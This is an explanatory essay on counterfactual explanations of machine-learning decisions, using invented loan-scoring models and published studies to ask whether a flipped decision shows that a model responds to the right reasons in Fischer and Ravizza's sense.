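# Counterfactual explanations as tests of whether a model responds to the right reasons

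## What counterfactual explanations and reasons-responsiveness are

A counterfactual explanation states how the input to a decision-making model would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise. A rejected loan applicant might learn that a higher income would have brought an approval. Computer scientists and lawyers developed these explanations to help people deal with automated decisions. Reasons-responsiveness comes from the philosophy of moral responsibility, where it is used to identify which people control what they do. An agent, or the process by which an agent decides, is reasons-responsive if it would decide differently when there was good enough reason to. Both ideas concern what would have happened had things been different, so counterfactual explanations seem like a possible test of whether a model responds to the right reasons.

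### Classifiers and counterfactual explanations

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. Its inputs, called features, are recorded facts about a case, such as a loan applicant's income, existing debts and years in their present job. Many classifiers compute a score from the features and compare it with a threshold. For loans, the classifier might approve applications that score above the threshold and refuse those below it. In machine learning, a training procedure produces the scoring rule, so nobody writes it by hand. The procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until the scores fit a large set of past cases. The weights then usually stay fixed while the model handles new cases.

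If a bank's model uses only income and debt, each possible applicant is a point on a graph with income on one axis and debt on the other. The model divides the graph into a region of approvals and a region of refusals, and the line between them is the decision boundary. With three features the boundary becomes a surface, and with hundreds nobody can draw it. In every case, a change in an applicant's data changes the decision only if it moves the applicant's point across the boundary. A flip is a change in the model's decision caused by a change in its input.

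In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using such flips to explain automated decisions to the people subject to them. At the time, there was a dispute over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation. Most participants took explaining a decision to mean conveying the model's internal logic, which in a modern system can consist of millions of interacting variables. Even the small network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' grades from three features had 941 weights. Under their proposal, the person learns which external facts the decision depended on, not how the model works internally. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 a year does not get a loan, and the explanation is that the applicant would have got one with an income of £45,000.

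Under their general definition, a counterfactual explanation is a statement that the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and all the rest had stayed the same. Many such statements are true of any one decision, since an income of £100,000 would presumably have secured the loan too. Wachter and colleagues therefore describe an ideal version, which changes the values as little as possible. They call the result the "closest possible world", a phrase from the philosophy of counterfactuals. On the graph paper, it is the nearest point on the other side of the boundary. A distance measure (a rule for how large a change is) determines which point is nearest, and a search algorithm looks for it. They also thought that several different counterfactuals would often help a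 person more than the single closest one.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe counterfactual explanations as the standard approach in machine learning for helping people understand decisions about them and work out what might change the next one. These explanations take little computing power to produce and work on any kind of model. They are also easy to understand. Huang and Grote cite psychological research according to which children learn to reason about how the past might have gone differently between the ages of five and twelve.

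Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. In their account, an explanation describes what a belief or a score depends on, and that dependence need not reflect anything true about the world. Their example is someone who believes a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The belief would change if the star sign were different, so the star sign explains the belief in their sense, although it is not evidence of honesty.

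### Normative and motivating reasons

The Capricorn case shows the difference between what philosophers call normative and motivating reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against a decision, whether or not the person deciding considers it. A motivating reason is the consideration on which the person actually based the decision. An applicant's ability to repay comfortably is a normative reason for a lender to approve the loan. The applicant's star sign is not a normative reason, though it might well be a superstitious loan officer's motivating reason.

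The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor, or finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it. An honest Chancellor acts for that reason, so it is also her motivating reason. A corrupt Chancellor introduces the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Nobody could tell the two apart from the decision alone. One would have to ask what each would have done if, for example, the husband had sold his company, or studies had found that the tax did nothing for children's health.

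An example from Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, shows that a person can have a motivating reason without a normative one, and the reverse. A man jumps into a canal because he mistakenly believes he has reason to, so he has a motivating reason but no normative reason to jump. If he has also failed to notice that the canal is frozen, he has a normative reason not to jump, but this reason doesn't motivate him because he doesn't know about the ice.

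Normative reasons can also compete. A speaker may have a reason to tell a joke because it is funny and a reason to keep quiet because it will embarrass someone in the room. What the speaker ought to do depends on which reason is stronger. When philosophers of responsibility write of a "sufficient reason to do otherwise", they mean, roughly, a reason strong enough to justify a different action even after competing reasons are taken into account.

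### Fischer and Ravizza's account

*Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) illustrates reasons-responsiveness with the example of Emma, who is playing a video game. If her best friend Henry rang and needed a lift to the hospital, she would stop playing for that reason. Her playing is reasons-responsive even on an evening when nobody rings, because reasons-responsiveness depends on what she would do across a range of possible situations.

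John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the most influential version of the theory. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) argue that to have the control that moral responsibility requires, a person must act from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons in a certain way. By a mechanism they mean the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation, an irresistible craving, or a scientist's interference with the brain.

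Some accounts of reasons-responsiveness focus on the mechanism behind an action, and not only on what the person could have done, because of a thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969. In a common version, Jones is deciding whether to cheat in an exam. A neuroscientist named Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain that will make him cheat if he shows any inclination not to. Jones decides to cheat for his own reasons, so the chip stays idle. He could not have done otherwise, yet many philosophers judge him responsible. If they are right, asking whether Jones would have refrained given a good reason can't settle whether he is responsible, because the chip guarantees that he would not have. It is more useful to hold fixed the process that actually ran, Jones's own deliberation, and ask how it would have responded to a good reason to stay honest.

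Fischer and Ravizza's test of the mechanism has two parts, with very different standards. The first, receptivity, requires the agent to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, when the same kind of mechanism is at work. The agent must recognise them in a pattern that makes sense to an outsider who knows the agent's values and beliefs. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, explain why a pattern is needed with an example adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's book. Eric is thinking of buying a Super Bowl ticket, and he sees the price of $1,000 as a reason not to. But he would not see a price of $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000 as a reason not to. Eric gets one case right, but he plainly doesn't understand why a ticket's high price is a reason not to buy it.

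The second part is reactivity, which means acting on the reasons one recognises. Here Fischer and Ravizza require much less. There need only be one possible situation in which the agent would react to a sufficient reason to do otherwise. A case from Coates and Swenson helps to show why they require so little. Thomas has promised to collect a friend from the airport, but he stays in to watch one of his favourite films on television, knowing that he ought to go. A strong standard would hold agents responsible only if they would do otherwise whenever they had sufficient reason to. It would excuse Thomas, because he had such a reason and ignored it. That is the wrong result, since people who see what they should do and do not bother to do it are among the clearest candidates for blame. Fischer and Ravizza call their standard moderate reasons-responsiveness. It lies between the strong standard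 and a weak one that they had sketched earlier but came to think too permissive, because it did not require a pattern of recognition.

Critics have objected that this test is too easy to pass. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years and makes him miss his daughter's wedding. Fred would leave the house if it were on fire. He therefore passes the test of reacting to at least one sufficient reason, but Mele doubted that he is responsible for missing the wedding. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that Fred counts as responsible but add that they would not be inclined to blame him. They argue that he differs from a person with an irresistible urge, whom no reason would move. They rely on the principle that "reactivity is all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to the others.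 On this view, the fact that Fred would leave a burning house is evidence that his mechanism could also have responded to the wedding.

That principle is a claim about how human agency works, and anyone who doubts it will want to see more than one reaction before calling a mechanism responsive. Michael McKenna has suggested such a requirement. Coates and Swenson leave the threshold open and argue that reactivity comes in degrees. An agent is more reactive the closer the nearest possible situation in which the agent acts on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. They compare Thomas with Marcia, who breaks the same promise because depression keeps her on the couch. Marcia would get up for a million dollars, or if she smelled smoke. Thomas would need far less, so he deserves more of the blame. Their measure resembles the closest counterfactual of Wachter and colleagues, since both depend on how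 much must change before the decision does.

### The tracking condition

Fischer and Ravizza developed their account for human beings, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) extended it to machines in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They were responding to the international debate on autonomous weapons, in which many states and scholars had endorsed "meaningful human control" over the use of force without a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They adapt Fischer and Ravizza's question to ask whether the behaviour of the whole system of operators, software and hardware varies with the relevant moral reasons of human beings. They call this requirement tracking. Their second requirement, tracing, is that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both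 what it can do and that others may hold them to account for it.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose some viewers leave a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal to make coffee. While they are out, rain stops play and the BBC switches to a recording of last year's final between the same players, which Federer also won. The viewers come back, see him serve for the match, and turn off the television convinced that he is this year's champion. Later the match resumes and he does win. Their belief is true and they had good grounds for it, but it was not knowledge, because they would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Nozick added two conditionals to the definition of knowledge to rule out such cases: if P were not the case, the person would not believe P, and if P were the case, the person would believe it. A belief that meets both conditions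 tracks the fact much as a thermometer's reading tracks the temperature of a room.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the conditionals to a system that tells a military officer whether children are present at a target. If no children were there, the system would not report any, and if children were there, it would report them. Both conditionals are necessary because a system that never reported children would satisfy the first but fail the second, and a system that always reported them would do the reverse. A probabilistic system can meet the condition without being perfect, provided that someone sets a reasonable threshold for how reliable its responses must be for the purpose at hand.

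To track reasons, a system must get the facts right and also follow the reasons that those facts give people. If the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, whom the law might treat as legitimate targets, the officer's moral reasons change, and the system's behaviour should change with them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) state in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a system tracks a reason only if a change in the reason would change what the system does. Tracking does not guarantee decent conduct, since a weapon that faithfully carries out a commander's unlawful plan can also satisfy this condition. The account leaves open whose reasons should count.

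Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe an image classifier that had learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by the snow in the background. It sorted new pictures correctly because most of the wolf pictures had snow and the husky pictures had none, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Its correct answers did not reveal this problem. Asking how it would label a picture if the animal changed and the snow stayed does reveal it.

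### From the flip to the test

That question about a different picture resembles a counterfactual explanation because Wachter and colleagues built their definition on a conditional closely related to Nozick's first. Nozick's conditional is that if P were false, the person would not believe P. Wachter and colleagues' is that if Q were false, the person would not believe P, where Q can be any fact on which the belief depends, not just the fact it is about. Q could even be a person's star sign.

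The parts of the two theories also seem to correspond. Fischer and Ravizza hold the mechanism fixed, and a trained model whose weights no longer change is about as fixed as a mechanism can be. They then ask whether the agent would react differently in another possible situation. A changed input looks like such a situation, and a flip in the model's decision looks like a reaction. Models are also easier to test than people, since anyone with access to a model can give it a second application, whereas nobody can rerun Fred's morning with a fire in the house.

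The model rejects the applicant from the earlier example at an income of £30,000 and accepts them at £45,000. Income affects whether a borrower can repay, and changing it changed the decision. Does that show that the model responds to the right reasons?

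## How a counterfactual explanation is computed and why one decision has many

The answer depends partly on where the £45,000 came from. A search program finds such figures, and whoever sets up the program makes choices that do not show in the finished explanation. A small invented model makes those choices visible. Suppose a bank scores its applicants like this:

score = 0.05 × income + 0.2 × years in present job + 0.7 × postcode group − 3

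Income is in thousands of euros, and the postcode group is 0 or 1 depending on the part of town. The bank approves any application that scores 0 or above. An applicant who earns €40,000, has been in the job for two years and lives in group 0 scores 2 + 0.4 + 0 − 3 = −0.6, so the bank refuses the loan.

The applicant's score is 0.6 short of the threshold. Earning €12,000 more a year or spending three more years in the job would each add exactly 0.6, and living in the other postcode group would add 0.7. Any one of these changes would flip the decision, so it has at least three counterfactual explanations. Many others combine a smaller rise in income with fewer extra years in the job.

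### The search for the nearest flip

Wachter and colleagues treat the search as a minimisation problem. Among all possible inputs x', the program looks for the one that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

Here x is the applicant's real data and x' is an altered version of it. The trained model is f, so f(x') is the model's score for the altered data. The target score, y', is 0 in the loan example. The first part of the formula penalizes missing the target, and squaring makes a large miss count for much more than a small one. The second part, d(x, x'), is the distance between the real and altered data. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily a miss weighs against distance.

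The search uses an optimiser, the program that adjusts the model's weights during training, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the data instead. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser able to train the classifier seemed to work equally well for this search.

The program starts with random values for x'. It calculates which small change to each feature would lower the total, makes those changes, and repeats this until no small change lowers the total further. Then it checks whether the score is close enough to the target. If not, it raises λ and solves the problem again.

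The loan example shows why λ has to rise. Suppose that only income may change, and that every extra €10,000 counts as one unit of distance. With λ at 1, the best solution is to change nothing, because each step towards approval adds more to the distance than it takes off the penalty. The best solution is an extra €2,000 when λ is 2, €10,000 when λ is 10, and €11,800 when λ is 100. The result approaches €12,000 but never reaches it, so somebody must decide how large a gap is acceptable. In a test on a model that predicts diabetes, Wachter and colleagues asked what would give a patient a risk score of 0.5, and the counterfactuals they printed had scores of 0.51.

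The invented loan model is so simple that the search is unlikely to go wrong. With a neural network, the quantity to be minimised can have many local minima, which are points where any small change makes it larger. A program that only takes steps that lower the quantity stops at a minimum that depends on where it started. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search from several random starting points and kept the best result. They pointed out that the other minima could serve as a varied set of counterfactuals. The search can therefore find several explanations for one applicant, even with the same model and formula.

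### Distance measures

Identifying the nearest counterfactual requires deciding how much a change in one feature counts relative to a change in another, and nothing about the model determines how many euros are equivalent to a year in a job. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call this a key challenge for the whole approach, because there is no meaningful way to map the features' numerical scales onto one another.

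Wachter and colleagues suggest, as a sensible first choice, dividing the change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, and then adding up the results. Suppose five past applicants earned €20,000, €30,000, €40,000, €50,000 and €100,000. The median is €40,000. The five incomes differ from it by €20,000, €10,000, €0, €10,000 and €60,000, and the median of those differences is €10,000, so any change in income is divided by €10,000. The advantage of using medians is that this figure would be the same if the richest applicant had earned €1 million.

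In this example, the scale for years in the job is 2, and a change of postcode group counts as 1. The table gives the size of four changes that would each flip the decision. Summed distance is the total of the scaled changes. Euclidean distance, or straight-line distance, is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Change | Summed distance, income scale 10 | Euclidean distance, income scale 10 | Summed distance, income scale 15 | Number of features changed |
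|---|---|---|---|---|
| €12,000 more income | 1.2 | 1.2 | **0.8** | **1** |
| Three more years in the job | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **1** |
| The other postcode group | **1.0** | 1.0 | 1.0 | **1** |
| About €7,300 more and 1.2 more years | 1.33 | **0.94** | 1.09 | 2 |

With summed distance and an income scale of 10, the nearest counterfactual is the one with the other postcode. With Euclidean distance, it changes both income and time, because squaring makes two modest changes add up to a shorter distance than one large change. Summed distance tends to put the whole change into the feature that raises the score most per unit of distance. Wachter and colleagues preferred it because an explanation that mentions only one or two features is easier to understand.

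The third column changes only the scale. If the five past applicants had earned €10,000, €25,000, €40,000, €55,000 and €100,000, the median absolute deviation would have been €15,000, and the nearest counterfactual would have been the one about income. The applicant gets the postcode counterfactual when the scale is below €12,000 and the income one when it is above. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, and only the past applicants' incomes differ. Counting changed features instead leaves a three-way tie, which the program might break by the order in which it tries the features.

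Wachter and colleagues saw the same effect in the network that predicts law students' grades. They kept the network fixed and asked what would have to change for each of five students to get a prediction of 0, which stands for an average student. The first student had a prediction of 0.17, a grade-point average of 3.1 and an entrance exam score of 39. With unscaled Euclidean distance, the nearest counterfactual cut the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a drastic change in them adds little to the distance. For two other students, this measure produced impossible grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Once they scaled each feature by its spread, the first student's counterfactual had a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34. With summed distance, only the exam score changed, falling to 34.

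These measures also count changes in the data, not how hard those changes are to make. A scale computed from past applicants doesn't include a particular applicant's circumstances. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who could get credit either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the job for another six months. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, waiting makes more sense. If the applicant needs the money now and could move to a better-paid job at once, income is more useful to mention, although changing jobs would also reset the length of employment to zero.

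### Diverse counterfactuals and other demands

One response to the problem is to stop looking for a single winner. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, a method that searches for a whole set of counterfactuals at once. It minimises

average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the applicant − λ₂ × diversity

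The minus sign means that a more varied set gets a better result. Mothilal and colleagues measure diversity as the determinant of a table that records how similar each counterfactual is to every other, with similarity defined as 1/(1 + distance). For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 minus the square of their similarity. Identical counterfactuals have a similarity of 1, so their diversity is 0. In the loan example, with summed distance and an income scale of 10, "€12,000 more" and "€13,000 more" have a diversity of 0.17, while "€12,000 more" and "the other postcode" have a diversity of 0.90.

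DiCE also uses a different penalty for failing to reach the desired decision. Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, with approval above 0.5. DiCE's penalty drops to zero once the score is a fixed margin above the threshold, because aiming for exactly 1 would require large changes to turn a refusal into a near-certain approval.

Mothilal and colleagues tested the method on four data sets, covering incomes, bail decisions and two kinds of credit, with 500 cases from each and up to ten counterfactuals per case. Nearly all the counterfactuals it returned for neural networks were distinct and flipped the decision. Methods without a diversity term did well when asked for one counterfactual, but the share of usable ones fell as the number requested grew. On the bail data, most of the ten that the next-best method returned were duplicates or failed to flip the decision. Diverse counterfactuals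 were further from the original case on average because they were more spread out.

Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a single woman of 22 who left education after high school and works 45 hours a week in a service job. The model predicts that she earns no more than $50,000. It would have predicted a higher income if she had been 34 and self-employed with a doctorate. It would also have done so if she had been married, had gone to professional school and worked 57 hours a week, or if she had been a married man of 65 with a master's degree. Each of these counterfactuals correctly describes the model's predictions. Mothilal and colleagues suspect that marriage appears because married people in the data have higher incomes, not because getting married would raise her income.

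A person can learn more about the model from such a set than from one counterfactual. As a stand-in for a user, Mothilal and colleagues built a very simple second classifier that used only the original case and at most ten counterfactuals, and gave any new case the same outcome as the nearest of these. It predicted the real model's decisions on cases near the original about as well as LIME, an established explanation method that draws on 5,000 sample points. This test measures what an ideally rational reader could infer, and real readers may infer less.

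DiCE is still a standard point of comparison, for instance in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026). But people want more from counterfactuals than diversity. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists three common criteria: closeness to the original case, plausibility and sparsity. A plausible counterfactual resembles cases that really occur, unlike the student with a grade average of 8.4. A sparse one changes few features. DiCE handles sparsity after the main search by restoring slightly changed numerical features to their original values, as long as the decision stays flipped.

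People who want advice also need changes they can make. DiCE lets a user name the features that may vary, or set limits such as a maximum income. In the loan example, a bank might reasonably rule out the postcode because few people will move house to get a loan. The nearest counterfactual by summed distance on the original scales is then €12,000 more income.

Allowing only changeable features to vary improves the advice but makes the explanation less useful as a test of the model's reasons. One of the first things a critic would want to know is whether the model relies on race, sex or the part of town where someone lives, and the rule excludes these features. Mothilal and colleagues let such features vary in their bail example. The search found that the person would have got bail if they had been white, or if the charge had been a misdemeanour instead of a felony. This is useless as advice,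 but Mothilal and colleagues note that it raises questions about racial bias in the model.

Someone has to choose a weight or a rule for each added requirement. Mothilal and colleagues set the weights λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 after trying a range of values. They used the same values for everyone because they thought it would be problematic to give different people explanations made with different settings.

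### How far the methods disagree

Computing a counterfactual explanation involves many choices, so different programs give different explanations of the same decision. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares the explanations that ten counterfactual algorithms give for one credit applicant in an Australian data set, and they vary widely.

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured the variation across 40 data sets. They trained two models on each, a neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. For 200 cases per model, they produced explanations with ten counterfactual algorithms and two methods of other kinds, for a total of 192,000 explanations. Some of the algorithms follow the slope of the model's score, as Wachter and colleagues did, while others search the training data for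 the most similar person who got the other outcome.

One case, from census data on incomes, is a widowed Native American woman of 26 who does repair work for a local government. The model predicts that she earns less than $50,000. According to two of the algorithms, a capital gain of $8,614 would have changed the prediction. DiCE returned a larger capital gain together with an age of 50. Another algorithm changed her features to those of a 39-year-old man with a master's degree and a different marital status. Another, which picks a real person from the training data, returned a 29-year-old Black woman from Ecuador who works as a cleaner or handler. One algorithm found no counterfactual. Together, the explanations changed 13 of the 14 features.

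On average across the data sets, 99.6% of a model's features were missing from at least one of the ten counterfactual explanations of a case. A high figure is expected, because a feature counts as missing if a single algorithm leaves it unchanged, and counterfactual explanations are meant to leave most features unchanged. The sparsest algorithm changed only about 15% of the features, so it alone left out about 85%. Still, the figure shows that someone who can choose between algorithms can keep almost any feature out of the explanation. Including a particular feature is harder. On average, 62% to 63% of the features appeared in at least one explanation, with a range from about 20% to 100% depending on the data set.

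Comparing algorithms in pairs gives a better picture of ordinary disagreement. Two algorithms can both aim for close counterfactuals and still find different ones. Two variants of one algorithm, which pursue nearly the same goal by the same route, agreed fairly well. With random forests, the second variant left unchanged 17% of the features that the first changed. DiCE and the sparser of these variants agreed much less, although both aim only for closeness. With random forests, 59% of the features that DiCE changed did not appear in the other's explanation, and with neural networks the figure was 68%.

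Brughmans and colleagues also looked for the sources of the variation. Together, the explanations from algorithms that aim for plausibility covered over 20 percentage points more of the features than those from algorithms that aim only for closeness, mainly because each explanation changes more features. The variation also depended on the data set, though neither its number of features nor the model's accuracy explained much of this effect. The pattern was almost the same for random forests and neural networks, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the explanation algorithms rather than from how one type of model decides.

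### Equally accurate models

The model can also vary. A bank retrains it from time to time, and the original could have turned out differently because training starts from random weights. Many models can be about equally accurate overall and still treat individual cases differently. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman introduced.

Suppose that the bank's second model is as accurate as the first but puts less weight on income and more on time in the job:

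score = 0.03 × income + 0.4 × years in present job + 0.7 × postcode group − 2.6

The applicant also scores −0.6 under this model, and the bank refuses the loan. But an extra €12,000 now adds only 0.36, which is too little to change the decision. If the applicant had been told about the €12,000 under the first model and had then earned it, the bank would refuse them again. The advice was correct for the first model but fails under this one because the nearest counterfactual lies right on the decision boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary can undo it.

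Studies of another type of explanation, which ranks features by importance, show that such differences are common and easy to misread. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, trained 100 models to explain drivers' actions in traffic scenes. All of them performed within 2% of each other, yet they differed significantly over which features mattered. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, then tested whether such differences are real. They took pairs of models whose explanations had different top features and checked whether each model reacted more strongly to its own top feature than the other model did. The check failed for 66% to 76% of the pairs, depending on the data and the method, so the explanations differed more than the models' behaviour. Pairs with different top features were a small minority, however, and the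 data sets were simple.

An advantage of counterfactuals is that we can check them by entering the altered data and seeing whether the decision flips. If two models have different nearest counterfactuals for the same applicant, their decision boundaries lie in different places. This still leaves open what to tell the applicant.

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, propose to look for the nearest counterfactual that works for every model of nearly equal quality. They start with the best model and consider all those whose error on the training data, as measured by the loss function, is at most slightly higher. It is not feasible to list these models, so Turbal and colleagues approximate the set with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around the weights of the best model. It is long in the directions in which the weights can change a lot without doing much harm to accuracy, and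 short in the others. For a linear model this leads to a simple condition:

score from the best model − safety margin ≥ threshold

The safety margin is the largest amount by which any model inside the ellipsoid could lower the altered application's score. If the condition holds, all of these models approve the application.

If a change has to satisfy only the two invented loan models, and the postcode is excluded, the nearest one by summed distance is about €8,600 more income and 0.86 more years in the job. Its distance is 1.29, compared with 1.2 for the €12,000 that satisfied only the first model. Turbal and colleagues prove that, for linear models in general, a counterfactual lies further away the wider the set of models it must satisfy.

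The researchers tested ElliCE against three other methods that also aim for robustness. On medical data about diabetes, 98% of ElliCE's counterfactuals worked for every model in a group of retrained neural networks, compared with 48%, 86% and 94% for the other methods. When the researchers instead made near-equal models by deliberately disturbing the weights, ElliCE stayed at 98% and T:Rex at 94%, but the other two methods fell from 48% to 8% and from 86% to 31%. On a set of credit applications, all of ElliCE's counterfactuals still worked after the weights were disturbed, but almost none of T:Rex's did. The robust counterfactuals were often farther from the original case. On the diabetes data, their average distance was between 2.2 and 3.2, depending on how the researchers had made the other models, compared with 1.9 for the method that fell from 86% to 31%.

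The guarantee covers only the models in the ellipsoid, which simplifies the true set. For neural networks, these models can differ only in the last layer of weights. Turbal and colleagues also prove that their problem has a single solution, and present this as an answer to having many explanations for one decision. The proof assumes Euclidean distance and, in its full form, a linear model. Someone who chooses a different distance measure or different scales will still get a different counterfactual, as in the loan example.

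*Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that runs several models side by side. The bank can decide by majority vote, but it is less obvious which explanation a rejected applicant should get. The bank could pass on the counterfactuals of all the models in the majority, but one model's counterfactual may not work for another. Or it could keep only those that work for the entire majority, but there may be none. In one of the paper's examples, three models out of five reject. The first model's counterfactual fails on the second, the second's fails on the first, and the third's fails on the second, so the bank has none to offer.

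One method chooses the decision and the explanation together, using computational argumentation, a field that studies how to reach conclusions from conflicting claims. It treats each model and each counterfactual as an argument. Two models conflict if they decide the case differently, and a model conflicts with a counterfactual that does not flip its decision. Each model supports its own counterfactual. Conflicting arguments attack each other, but if the bank prefers some models, say for their accuracy, a less preferred model cannot attack a more preferred one. The method then picks the largest group of models and counterfactuals that has no internal conflict and can counter every attack from outside.

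In the five-model example, when accurate and simple models are preferred, the winning group contains the two models that accept the applicant and their counterfactuals. The applicant gets the loan even though the other three models refused it, because a change that would reverse one of those refusals would not always reverse the others. Jiang and colleagues accept that the majority can be overruled so that there is always a valid explanation to give.

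The new method did little harm to accuracy in the researchers' experiments, which used 150 neural networks for each of three data sets on credit and reoffending. On the home-credit data, majority voting was right in 71.4% to 71.6% of cases and the new method in 70.9% to 71.4%. When set to prefer accurate models, the new method reached 72.0% to 72.8%, but the researchers had ranked the models by their accuracy on the same test cases, so some gain was to be expected. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* takes a related approach by redefining a counterfactual explanation to refer to the decisions of groups of models instead of one.

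These repairs make the advice more dependable, but they are less suited to finding out why the deployed model made its decision. A counterfactual that has to work for many models lies further from the original case than the deployed model requires, so it overstates how much would have had to change. Fischer and Ravizza would hold the bank's first model fixed as the mechanism here, and a second model that reacts differently to income does not change what the first one did.

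### One explanation among many

Having many true counterfactuals for one decision is not a fault in a model, since people who weigh several considerations have them too. A loan officer who refused an applicant after considering income and job security could honestly say that either a higher income or a longer record in the job would have changed her mind. A decision that only one change could have reversed would be stranger, because it would mean that the decider ignored everything else or that nothing else could have made up the difference.

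For the same reason, two counterfactual algorithms can disagree without either being wrong or the model being erratic. Brughmans and colleagues point out that every counterfactual explanation is correct in the sense that the change it describes does flip the decision. Each explanation gives part of the information about what the decision depended on. A developer looking for faults in a model can use all of these explanations, and so can an applicant who is free to choose between several ways to get a different decision.

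A bank can mislead an applicant by reporting one of these counterfactuals as the reason for a refusal. In the first loan model, it is true that an extra €12,000 of income would have been enough. But "You were refused because of your income" wrongly implies that only income mattered and the rest of the application was in order. If the income scale is 15, the applicant hears about income and not the postcode, although the scale is no part of how the model decides. The applicant then cannot tell that the same application from the other side of town would have succeeded. Wachter and colleagues warn against the corresponding inference about race. If a counterfactual changes someone's race, the decision depended on race, but if it leaves race unchanged, race may still have played a part. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* discusses how a provider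 can pick a convenient counterfactual on purpose, but a default setting can also mislead applicants without anyone intending it.

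## What a single flipped decision shows about responsiveness to reasons

Searching for a change that flips a decision is different from testing whether a model responds to reasons. Suppose the bank hides nothing and correctly tells the applicant on €40,000 that an income of €52,000 would have brought an approval. Income affects whether a borrower can repay, so the model seems as if it would have reacted to a good reason. But the search started from the approval and looked for a change in the inputs that would produce it. A test of responsiveness starts from a change in a reason, such as income, and checks whether the decision changes as it should.

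### Starting from the outcome or from the reason

A search program starts with the outcome, approval, and looks for the smallest change to the application that would produce it. To test reasons-responsiveness, the tester instead describes a case in which there is sufficient reason to approve, such as one where the applicant could easily afford the repayments, and then checks whether the model approves.

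It matters whether a test starts from a flipped decision or from a reason, because a search for a flip almost always succeeds. If a model approves even one possible application, every applicant it refuses has a counterfactual explanation, since enough changes would turn their application into the approved one. This is true even of a model that approves only people whose surname begins with M. An applicant called Novak would learn, correctly, that a different surname would have got them the loan. The existence of a flip therefore shows only that the model doesn't refuse everybody. A model can fail a test that starts from a reason, such as income. The surname model would refuse Novak at any income, which would count against it.

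Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, break Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of reactivity into four clauses. There must be a possible situation in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent recognises the reason, and the agent does otherwise for that reason. A flip in a model with fixed weights shows that the same mechanism operated and produced a different decision. It doesn't show that there was a reason for the different decision, which needs a separate argument. For the extra €12,000, the argument might be that a person on €52,000 can afford this loan. There is no such argument for the other postcode, because living across town doesn't in itself make anyone better able to repay. That flip is not a reaction to a reason, and it suggests that the model responds to something irrelevant.

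Even a decision that flips on income can flip at the wrong point. If the applicant still couldn't afford the loan on €52,000, the model would approve it without sufficient reason. If they could already afford it on €40,000, the model ignored a sufficient reason to approve it. In both cases, €12,000 more would still have changed the decision.

It can be hard to tell what made a person act differently. If a concertgoer leaves without a ticket after the price goes up, the price may have put them off, or they may have remembered another engagement. But when a tester changes only the income in an application and the model's decision flips, nothing else in the application can have caused the change. A single counterfactual can therefore show that the model reacted to a reason in one case, provided that the changed feature gives a reason to decide differently.

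### One reaction and a pattern of reactions

Suppose another bank uses the same scoring rule but also refuses anyone who earns more than €55,000, perhaps because the few high earners among its past customers happened to default. For an applicant with two years in the job who lives in postcode group 0, this capped model approves incomes from €52,000 to €55,000. If the applicant earns €40,000, both banks can truthfully say that €12,000 more would have been enough. A search for the nearest flip stops when it reaches the approved region, so it doesn't test higher incomes such as €70,000, which the capped model refuses.

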